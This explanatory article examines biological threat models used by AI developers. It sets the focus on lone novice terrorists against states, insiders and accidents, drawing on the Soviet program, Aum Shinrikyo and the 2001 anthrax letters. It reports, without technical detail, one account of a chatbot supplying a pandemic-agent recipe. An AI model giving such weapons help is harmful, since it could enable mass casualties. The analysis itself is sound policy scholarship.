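# Lone terrorists, states, insiders and accidents in AI biological threat models

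## The possible actors and the charge of bias

A biological threat model describes who might cause harm with a disease-causing organism or a toxin, by what route, and with what skills and resources. Defense planners wrote them long before chatbots existed, and companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too. By July 2025 every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk, according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The usual question is whether a model would help someone with little training make a weapon. Critics think this question draws attention away from governments, scientists who already have access to dangerous materials, and laboratory accidents. Defenders answer that AI changes the danger from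 untrained people the most.

### Hersman and Nelson's article

The best-known recent statement of the charge of bias is a February 2026 opinion article in TIME, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*. Hersman and Nelson (2026) wrote that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and pays much less attention to every other scenario.

Hersman and Nelson take the alarm about AI seriously. They open with Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector who carried a sealed container of test tubes into a White House office building in 2023 to brief officials. The contents could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson accept that AI has lowered the barriers. They also credit the companies with acting, through voluntary commitments announced at a 2024 summit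 in Seoul, and attribute this to some mixture of real concern and fear of lawsuits.

Hersman and Nelson object that the focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They also want separate tests for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Each involves different technical steps from a pandemic virus, so a test built around the virus reveals little about the others. These weapons could still kill many people, and an attack with them is more probable than one with a pandemic virus. Yet some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic and give no comparable detail on chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be practising for a biological one, and that a safety system that reacts only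 to the most catastrophic threats will miss this warning sign.

Hersman and Nelson propose that governments and companies work together, because governments hold classified intelligence about who wants these weapons, while companies hold data on suspicious users and know what their models can do. They would put people with the right clearances from both sides in one place. They cite the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as precedents. The protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The BWC, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or holding biological weapons but has no verification system.

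The criticism comes from people who work on AI risk themselves. Rebecca Hersman ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction, until January 2025. She is now a senior research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to GovAI's *Rebecca Hersman*, and works part-time with the RAND Corporation. Cassidy Nelson, a physician with an Oxford doctorate in biology, is head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to its page *Cassidy Nelson*. Nelson and Rose had earlier warned in *Report launch* that without a calibrated understanding, people might overstate the threats where AI meets biology or fail to recognize them.

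The article contains no count of studies, tests or budgets by type of actor, so readers must rely heavily on the authors' standing to accept the charge of bias. The charge also combines two separate complaints, one about weapons and one about actors. A company that added chemical and explosive tests would cover more weapons without having examined any states. The opening story about Casagrande involves one man and a chatbot, the scenario that the authors think gets too much attention (though he was a trained scientist, which matters below). The article does not mention insiders or accidents.

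### Five sources of harm

Harm can come from at least five sources. A lone actor is one person, or a very small cell, without the backing of an organization or a state. An organized group has members, money and a division of labor but no government backing. An insider has legitimate access to dangerous materials, to facilities or to unrestricted AI models, and misuses it. A state program is a government's organized effort to develop biological weapons. An accident causes harm without malice, for example through a laboratory infection or an experiment with an unforeseen result.

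| Source | How many | Skill | Access | Motive | What deters or prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Potentially many people, very few with the wish | Usually low | Whatever the public can get | Grievance or ideology | Fear of arrest, if anything |
| Organized group | Few | Mixed; it can recruit | Money and premises | Ideology, sometimes apocalyptic belief | Infiltration, arrests, informers |
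| Insider | Everyone with legitimate access, very few with the wish | High | Already in hand | Grievance, ambition, money | Vetting, watchful colleagues, the risk of tracing |
| State program | A handful | High, in teams | Laboratories, budgets, secrecy | Military advantage, fear of rivals | Retaliation, exposure, harm to its own people |
| Accident | Grows with the number of laboratories and projects | Usually high | Authorized | None | Training, containment and oversight; deterrence does not apply |

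Motive explains much of why biological attacks are rare. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had decades of laboratory experience. They regard bioweapons as both hard to make and bad weapons, because an attacker can't time or aim a virus, and a gun, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable for almost any practical goal. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged states unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are so unwieldy, though the State Department has concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. Non-state actors have tried more often, with limited success. CNAS also found that policymakers had historically underrated the risk of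 accidents in the routine work of well-meaning scientists.

A measure that deters one source of biological threat may have no effect on another. The threat of retaliation matters to a government with territory and a population to protect, and DTRA, Hersman's former agency, described the March 2026 launch of a US framework for deterring biological weapons. But retaliation matters little to a person who expects to die in the attack.

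One person can fit more than one category. Bruce Ivins, the US Army researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, was an insider who, on the FBI's account, acted alone. Classifying him as a lone actor raises concern about what outsiders can learn, while classifying him as an insider directs attention to laboratory security and staff vetting. A lone actor is therefore not necessarily a novice, meaning a person with little or no laboratory training in the relevant field. Each company or study sets its own threshold for who counts as a novice.

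The phrase "lone wolf virus terrorist" specifies that the attacker works alone, uses a virus and wants to spread terror, but not how much the attacker knows. Company tests often set a level of skill and leave the affiliation open. A test of whether a model helps non-experts is therefore relevant to an untrained recruit in a terrorist organization as well as to a recluse. It would still not account for an organization's ability to split the work, pay for help and keep trying after a failure.

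### Skill, manuals and help from a machine

Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and by working beside others, which written instructions do not convey. For example, a manual on staining onion skin for the microscope lists the steps: peel off a thin layer, lay it flat in a drop of water, add the stain, and lower the glass cover. Beginners who follow every step still tear the layer or trap air bubbles. A technician who has made hundreds of slides can feel through the forceps when the layer is about to tear, but would struggle to describe that feeling in writing.

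Suppose that 40 of 100 beginners produce a usable slide with the manual and the internet, and 55 of 100 do so when they also have a chatbot. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system over what the same people could do without it, so the beginners' uplift is 15 percentage points. The technician succeeds 98 times in 100 either way, so her uplift is zero even though she is much better at the job than the beginners.

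The classroom can have a threat model for its microscopes too. If the teacher worries that an unsupervised beginner will crack a lens by turning the focus knob too far, the teacher can give a demonstration and fit a mechanical stop. If the worry is that the technician will sell the lenses, the teacher can keep an inventory. Neither precaution helps with the other problem, even though the microscopes are the same.

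It is hard to measure how much AI helps with dangerous biology. Anthropic measures this help, or uplift, by comparing its model with the internet, and concedes that written planning exercises are an imperfect proxy for carrying out a plan, which also takes tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the same word for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. A model can improve plans in an exercise without increasing actual harm, so the two measures can give different results for the same model. The evidence also ages quickly. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) recounts a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, where one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy dated from 2024 and used models from 2022.

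### Three claims inside the charge

The full charge of bias contains three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the next.

The plainest claim is descriptive: AI threat models center on unskilled non-state actors. Anthropic confirms that its own evaluations focus on whether models help non-experts, though it adds that this is "far from the only scenario". It tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. CNAS likewise called faster procurement of biological agents by non-state actors the most pressing AI-related concern. But the wider field is less uniform than the charge implies. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at Nelson's own think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI might help even Russia build something worse than anything yet seen. Participants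 at the 2025 meeting also discussed both wider access for ordinary users and greater capabilities for sophisticated ones.

A historical claim goes further, holding that the focus on amateurs was inherited from US homeland security after the attacks of September 2001, when governments reorganized themselves around terrorism. Hersman and Nelson do not make this claim, and it needs its own evidence of people, exercises and assumptions that passed from one field to the other. Remarks by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, hint at such a link. Taking questions on 13 October 2026 after his annual speech on threats to the country, he said that AI might give "comparatively low sophistication actors" new capability and went straight on to al Qaida in the 9/11 era, as LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported. But mentioning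 the two together is weak evidence that the focus on amateurs came from homeland security. McCallum was also paying attention to states. On the same occasion, he said that MI5 was devoting more resources to threats from foreign states than at any time since the Cold War, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

The claim that matters most for policy is that the focus on lone terrorists misplaces effort. This does not follow from the history, because an assumption with a disreputable origin can still be right. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, gives the claim some support. She regards organizations and states that already have scientists and high-containment laboratories as the most serious concern today, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek report of an analysis in the Guardian. The cases that Anthropic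 disclosed in September 2026 also give it some support, since none of them resembles the lone amateur. All five of its examples of biological misuse involved working scientists, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported, and one had a link to a military research institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. However, Anthropic said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of user turns up.

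A more radical objection is that both sides are putting their effort in the wrong place. The blogger almauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, replied to Hersman and Nelson that an angry loner would do better to buy a rifle, and that states with weapons programs could rely on agents they already know. He would spend the money on natural pandemics and laboratory security.

### Total risk and added risk

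The attention to amateurs has a simpler explanation than inherited bias. An assessment of an AI model should identify the people whose capabilities the model changes most, and they may not be the people who are already most dangerous. The onion-skin technician, for example, is already the most skilled person in the room and gains nothing from the chatbot.

For each source of deliberate harm, the expected harm in a year is roughly

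R = N × a × s × h

where N is the number of people or organizations of that kind, a the chance that one of them makes an attempt, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. R is the total risk. The risk that AI adds is R with AI minus R without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state programs account for 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 1,050 with it, while novices account for 10 without and 210 with. States remain five times as dangerous as novices. AI has nonetheless added 200 deaths through novices and only 50 through states, and a company that wants to limit the damage from its own product has good reason to start with the novices.

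Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons this way in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He worried about powerful AI in the hands of "malicious (but otherwise average) people", who already have the motive but lack the skill. In the formula, AI raises s for a group whose N may be large.

But the conclusion depends on the numbers. If AI raised the harm from state programs by 30 percent instead of 5, it would add 300 deaths there, more than the twenty-one-fold rise among novices would add. Amodei himself allows that experts with AI might cause destruction on a larger scale than before. AI could also affect states in ways other than increasing their skill. CNAS considered the still speculative possibility that AI could make biological weapons more precise, which would weaken governments' main reason for avoiding them. That would raise a, the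 chance of an attempt, for actors whose s and h are already high. Almauroni's account of states as content with what they have would then no longer apply.

The argument from added risk is also a better defense for companies than for governments, because a company answers for what its model contributes, while a government has to deal with the total risk, whatever the cause. Hersman and Nelson criticize the whole field, including the institutions that advise the companies. In its post, Anthropic partly agrees with them. It defends the early focus on non-experts but says that governments know more than any developer about threat actors' plans and intentions.

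## What the Soviet program and Aum Shinrikyo achieved

The chance that an attempt succeeds, s in the formula for expected harm, is especially hard to estimate. Few people have tried to build a biological weapon, and most of them failed. Arms control scholars therefore rely heavily on two cases: the Soviet Union, which ran the largest known biological weapons program, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that ran the most extensive one known outside any government.

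### The two programs

The main study of both the Soviet program and Aum Shinrikyo is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She concluded that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results. She and a colleague had interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programs, including scientists, technicians and managers.

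By her estimate, the Soviet program lasted about sixty years and cost about $35 billion. It employed thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Moscow signed the BWC in 1972 but continued the program in secret until the early 1990s. To maintain secrecy, the authorities limited contact between sites, which made it hard for a team with a problem to find the people who might have solved it. Managers punished failure harshly, and some staff faked results to please them. Even so, the program produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a press report on a defector, which is quoted in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book. Soviet scientists made working weapons from several long-known diseases. Their main task in the program's last two decades was to develop a new generation of engineered agents, but this never got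 past exploratory work.

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara preached a coming apocalypse, and after the cult's humiliation in the 1990 parliamentary elections he set out to hasten it. About a dozen members of his inner circle carried out the crimes. Ordinary members worked in the production buildings, often probably without knowing what they were making. The head of the biological program had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine, then did doctoral studies in virology.

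The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to spread biological agents in 1990 and 1993, and apparently harmed nobody. Police took samples in 1993 after neighbors complained of a smell, but nobody tested them until after March 1995, when cult members released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway.

| | Soviet program | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands, at hundreds of sites | An inner circle of about a dozen, with help from ordinary members |
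| Money | About $35 billion | About $10 million |
| Duration | About 60 years | About 6 years |
| Skill at the start | A long national tradition of relevant research | A program head trained in virology, and a medical doctor |
| Organization | Central planning, with sites kept apart | Asahara's personal rule, with interruptions for fear of the police |
| Outcome | Several working weapons, failure with engineered agents | No known human casualties from biological agents |

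Most of what outsiders know about Aum's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a CNAS study that drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them about this work in detail before, because Japanese investigators cared more about the sarin that had killed people. The account therefore depends on prisoners' memories of a project that had failed more than a decade earlier.

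Analysts disagree about what the failure means. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, noted that the cult had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and inferred that mass-casualty bioterrorism demands much more than people had claimed. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, is less reassured. He thinks so many things went wrong that fixing any one of them would not have saved the program, but he blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. Its members had short attention spans, which a later group might not share, and also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not resume biological work until 1992.

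### Why written instructions were not enough

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the barrier to making biological weapons is knowledge. Dangerous organisms occur in nature, the equipment has civilian uses, and scientists publish their methods. If these were enough, more governments and terrorist groups should have succeeded. She thinks analysts went wrong by borrowing a model from nuclear weapons, where the hard part is obtaining the material. Because biological material is easier to obtain, they concluded that the weapons were easy to make.

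The best evidence in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) comes from transfers between Soviet sites. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon, and the program assigned its production to Stepnogorsk, a facility in Kazakhstan. The staff there received extensive protocols and samples but still could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions then took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The designers of a Soviet smallpox weapon also had to work on site before another facility could produce it.

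The people at Stepnogorsk were state-backed professionals who had nearly everything a novice with a chatbot would lack, and the documents were still not enough. The case is weaker evidence about small attacks, because Stepnogorsk had to produce large quantities to military requirements, and a terrorist might settle for much less.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the trouble to where knowledge is held. Some of it is held by individuals, who may not know they have it. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, she gave an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues suspected them of lying. A former Soviet scientist later demonstrated his method at a British laboratory. The test involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. The British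 used animal grease, but he ran the thread behind his ears to pick up skin oil. The British then needed about a year of practice to match his results.

Other knowledge belongs to teams. People who have worked together for years can do things that none of them fully understands alone, and they lose much of that ability when the team breaks up. Knowledge also lies in an organization's habits and in how it divides up work. As a result, no single person can carry away all of a program's knowledge.

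After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to work for Iran or North Korea. She had thought this policy sensible. After studying how the institutes worked, she concluded that it suited those where individuals held the important knowledge, but that elsewhere the payments preserved teams that could restart a program.

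Even excellent scientists had to learn weapons work from the beginning. The leading virologists recruited by Vector, a Soviet center founded in the 1970s, spent about five years learning it with help from weapons scientists at another site. Veterans of the American weapons program told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

Secrecy slows learning. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which preceded the book of the same name, found that organization and management largely determine whether a program succeeds, and that hiding a program restricts the flow of knowledge inside it. Leaders of covert programs tend to prefer loyal people to competent ones. Iraq replaced capable scientists with loyalists, and South Africa once put a dentist in charge of a facility. Aum lost some of its practical knowledge when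 it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, as Philip Egert notes in the 2016 roundtable.

Her last step is that a designed agent is not yet a weapon. Several stages follow, each with its own skills and its own ways of failing, and someone has to make them fit together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt has six stages and a group has a 50 percent chance of getting through each. Its chance of getting through all six is

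s = 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent

If AI made the first stage certain to succeed and changed nothing else, s would rise only to about 3.1 percent. A test of that stage alone would show a large improvement but would be a poor measure of the danger. If AI instead helped modestly at every stage, raising each from 50 to 60 percent, s would be 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 percent, three times the original. Assessing the whole process, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants, could therefore reveal either more or less danger than testing a single stage.

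She also tried the argument on the veterans. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work from beginning to end, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, and finally admitted that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. This is suggestive, though asking an expert to think through every stage is likely to turn up obstacles.

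### The same argument applied to AI

In her 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats the alarm about AI as the latest version of a claim people have made since the 1980s, that each new technology will "de-skill" the work until untrained people can do it. Earlier versions were about gene synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, among others. She replies that AI-generated instructions are still written instructions. A user without the relevant background can't tell whether they are right, and recent experiments have found errors in them that a non-expert would miss. Even flawless instructions would not give anyone manual skill or the judgment to adapt a procedure to a different laboratory. Experts can make better use of the advice, but they too have to test it in the laboratory. George Mason University (2024) summarized a similar argument from her, that new tools, including AI, create new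 problems that take new expertise to solve.

She therefore wants analysts to ask which stage of development a technology helps, whether the benefit carries over to later stages, and what new skills it requires. She would strengthen export controls, because a covert program that has to buy from many suppliers ends up with parts that don't fit together. She would give the BWC a verification system with on-site inspections, since even the expectation of a visit can make a program stop work or move its equipment. She would wait to regulate AI until researchers have watched scientists use it in real experiments.

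The measures she favors work best against states and organized groups, which have supply chains to disrupt and facilities to inspect. They would do little to stop a lone actor, whom she considers unlikely to succeed. If she is wrong about that, waiting for evidence is risky because the systems will already be in wide use by the time it appears.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies disarmament, reached a similar position. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she and three co-authors examined the claim that chatbots were putting sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach, and called the risk hypothetical (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that language models might make sensitive information easier for non-experts to find, but pointed out that most of it was already online for anyone good at searching. They welcomed the attention and money that AI had brought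 to the subject, but warned that an "overly narrow threat focus" would lead people to overlook other risks. They proposed that governments, independent experts or a scientific advisory body under the BWC carry out structured assessments, which would consider why a state or a violent group would choose such a weapon.

The article came out about a year and a half before Hersman and Nelson's and makes part of the same complaint. According to its acknowledgment, the US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored it and guided its preparation. Arms control officials deal mainly with governments and treaties, so they had a professional reason to welcome a focus broader than lone terrorists. The sponsorship doesn't make the article wrong, and it shows that at least one part of the US government was funding work that questioned the prevailing story. More seriously, the article's historical case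 closely follows Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, including some of the wording, so the two are not independent findings. Its judgment of AI also applied to the models of September 2024, before Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Lentzos had made the same complaint about synthetic biology, the engineering of living things from designed genetic parts, before chatbots entered the debate. She considered it a myth that synthetic biology was easy, that hobbyists were doing sophisticated work, or that experts could readily make a pathogen more dangerous. She also doubted that terrorists wanted biological weapons capable of mass killing. She criticized Bill Gates for warning about bioterrorists, arguing that his warning might draw attention away from states. Her point about motive fits Aum less well, because its leader wanted mass death and kept trying after repeated failures.

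*What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja 2015) credits Kathleen Vogel, now at Arizona State University, with helping to bring tacit knowledge into this debate. In a 2013 book, she criticized analysts for looking at technical factors without the social conditions around them. More recently, she wrote for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum that AI could become a concern for weapons development but that the possibility "remains distant". She applies the same reasoning to proposals to monitor compliance with the BWC using AI. Software can search publications, purchases and satellite images for signs of a hidden program, but it handles only what people have recorded and is poor at judging tacit skill or intent.

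Exaggerating how easy biological weapons are to make may also have made matters worse. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in them because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Egert takes this remark from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Asahara came to suspect that American talk of easy bioterrorism was a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later argued that the defenses governments built after 2001 were more likely to encourage would-be developers than to deter them, according to the abstract in Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*.

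### RAND's reply

All of this evidence is old. Aum gave up on biology before most people had used the internet, and the Soviet program ended soon after the Cold War. Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 roundtable, asked whether the book's claims would still hold after CRISPR, which the book did not discuss. The sample is also tiny and consists largely of dictatorships and a cult, which manage scientists badly. The host of Hear This Idea raised the concern with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that the next group might have a better manager. She answered that secrecy would force even a good manager to choose people for loyalty and to keep them apart.

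Brent and McKelvey of RAND go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that tacit knowledge is not a dependable barrier and that safety assessments which rely on it may create a false sense of security. They define tacit knowledge so that anything someone manages to put into words is no longer tacit. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, they then divide what looks like tacit skill into separate abilities that a language model might be able to explain.

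Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned largely from the internet, and worked through unexpected problems alone. They consider this more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. They also asked three AI models from 2024 about a virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

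Breivik taught himself by trial and error, which is strong evidence against the view that practical skill passes only from master to apprentice, but he was doing chemistry. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the Aum study, said at its launch that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum comes close to a controlled comparison because it made a chemical weapon that killed people and failed completely with biology, under the same leader and with the same money and fear of the police. The comparison isn't perfect, because the cult's chemists may just have been better than its biologists.

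The test of the three models doesn't settle the matter either. It showed that the models could give correct advice, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that correct advice isn't enough. Her 2026 article objects to analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to laboratory tips that could be written down. The two sides disagree about how much of the missing skill a person can get from words plus practice, and laboratory trials of uplift are a better way to measure that than historical cases.

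Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is weaker on what machines cannot do. When the podcast host asked her about an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell the user whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could hold that sort of knowledge. But neural networks routinely learn from examples to recognize things for which nobody has written down a rule, so software might learn to spot healthy cells even if scientists can't explain what they look like. The user would still have to do the work by hand.

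Experts who agree that skill matters disagree widely about how many people have enough of it. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, while Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated between 40 and 70. They differed mainly over how hard one step is and whether colleagues would notice. Both were counting people with training and access to a laboratory, who are potential insiders. If tacit knowledge is as strong a barrier as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, it protects against novices but not against these people.

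### What the record implies about states

Most of the state programs in this history did badly, as Aum did, though critics of the lone-terrorist model sometimes cite it as if it showed that states are the greater danger. Iraq worked for twenty years and ended up with bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents. South Africa spent more than $30 million over twelve years and produced only poisons for assassinations. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years on a small arsenal that did not meet its military's needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the American and Soviet programs as successes, and limited ones. Anyone who takes Aum's failure as evidence that terrorists can't build these weapons has to draw a similar conclusion about most governments.

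Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the 2016 roundtable, objected more fundamentally that it never defines success. South Africa's program aimed to supply assassins, and death squads used what it made, so it looks like a failure only when judged against more ambitious goals. The Soviet program failed for years to produce a satisfactory battlefield weapon, but according to Hymans, the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk could have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing the other way. An army needs a weapon that it can aim and that spares its own troops. A program can fall far short of that standard and still be capable of causing a catastrophe, so the failure of past programs to satisfy their generals is weak evidence of safety.

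The history does support a narrower claim about capability, that only two superpowers, both with large scientific establishments, built substantial biological arsenals. It is little help in estimating a, the chance that a government would use such a weapon, which depends on what its leaders want and fear. Hymans calls the lone terrorist who builds a weapon of mass destruction in his basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". That description does not rule out a lone scientist in a government laboratory, which is what Bruce Ivins was, according to the FBI's account of the anthrax letters.

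## The 2001 anthrax letters and the policy built after them

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the Army's biodefense laboratory. By then the federal government had built extensive defenses against biological attack, mostly with foreign terrorists in mind.

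### The letters and the investigation

The letters went out in two batches. Two of the surviving letters are postmarked 18 September, a week after the hijackings, and two are postmarked 9 October. All four carried the date 09-11-01 and the lines "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great", according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The first victim, a photo editor in Florida, died on 5 October. Two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died over the next seven weeks. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail center in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

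The letters' wording suggested that Islamist terrorists had sent them, and senior officials concluded that they had. Peter Bergen, who has written widely on al-Qaeda, describes the officials' reaction in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. To President Bush and his war cabinet, the letters seemed to show that terrorists were already using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. Vice President Dick Cheney began traveling with a full biohazard suit.

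In the early years, investigators did not know whether a state, a foreign terrorist organization, a domestic group or an individual had sent the letters, and they examined more than 1,000 possible suspects. In August 2002 the public learned that one of them was Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI ruled him out only after new genetic tests led it, in 2007, to a single flask of spores in a part of the laboratory that he had never been able to enter.

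Ivins had created and maintained that flask. The Department of Justice also pointed to his skill with the equipment and the unusual hours he had spent in the laboratory just before each mailing. It argued that he had a motive because his life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took his own life in July 2008, so no jury weighed the evidence.

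The FBI asked outside scientists to review its laboratory work, but not its detective work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed the strain of anthrax and found that nobody had genetically engineered it. But the committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the FBI had not rigorously explored whether the same mutations could have arisen independently. The committee took no view on anyone's guilt. The Associated Press (2011) reported that one member called the evidence "not as definitive as stated", although the committee did not contradict the FBI's conclusion.

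The committee also found no basis for judging how much skill the sender needed. The letters are therefore not scientific evidence that only an expert could carry out such an attack, or that an amateur could. Late in its work, the committee learned about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Tests of the samples found inconsistent traces of DNA from the strain used in the letters, and no bacteria that would grow. The scientific evidence for a foreign source was weak, but the committee did not consider the question closed and asked for a fuller review.

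### Defenses against outsiders and insiders

Bush set up an Office of Homeland Security on 8 October 2001, three days after the first anthrax death, and a Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of American and South Korean policy, describes how 9/11 and the letters moved counterterrorism and the control of weapons of mass destruction to the top of the US agenda. The main measures relevant to biological attacks differ in whom they can stop.

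| Measure | What it does | Whom it works against |
|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Bars felons and nationals of listed state sponsors of terrorism, among others, from holding the most dangerous agents | Mainly outsiders |
| Bioterrorism Preparedness Act, 2002 | Makes laboratories register these agents and makes staff pass a federal background check | Outsiders trying to get in, and insiders with a record |
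| BioWatch, 2003 | Samples the air in large cities | Anyone who makes a large outdoor release |
| Project BioShield Act, 2004 | Set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs | Any attacker whose weapon the drugs can treat |
| Executive Order 13546, 2010 | Calls for tighter security around the most dangerous agents and for ways to ensure that staff are reliable | Mainly insiders |

Of these measures, only the 2010 order mainly addressed the kind of person the FBI blamed. It came almost nine years after the letters, although the military had introduced its own reliability checks in the meantime. Background checks catch people who have a record, but they do much less about a trusted scientist whose state of mind changes after he is hired. According to the Department of Justice, Ivins's e-mails showed him increasingly struggling with his mental health in the period before the attacks.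 A search of criminal records would not have revealed this, but a program that kept in touch with staff and their supervisors might have. The air samplers would not have helped, because the spores traveled in envelopes and escaped inside buildings.

BioShield is harder to classify because politicians justified it by pointing to terrorists, but a vaccine or a drug works the same way whoever caused the outbreak. In the formula for expected harm, both lower h, the harm from a successful attack, for states and insiders as well as for terrorists, and both can help after an accident. Critics therefore overstate their case when they treat all post-2001 spending as directed at lone terrorists.

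However, research into countermeasures also needs people who handle dangerous organisms, which raises N, the number of potential insiders. If the chance that any one of them turns to violence stays the same, doubling the staff doubles the expected number of insider attacks. This is a serious worry because, by the FBI's account, the letters came from a biodefense scientist who may have wanted to rescue his own field of research, and if so, the government's response gave him much of what he wanted.

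### Preparedness programs before 2001

The thinking behind these programs was older than the letters. In *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, traced it to the Clinton administration using official documents, memoirs and interviews with nine participants. She argued that a small group of officials and advisers politically linked terrorism to biological weapons, over specialists' objections and without resolving how likely an attack was.

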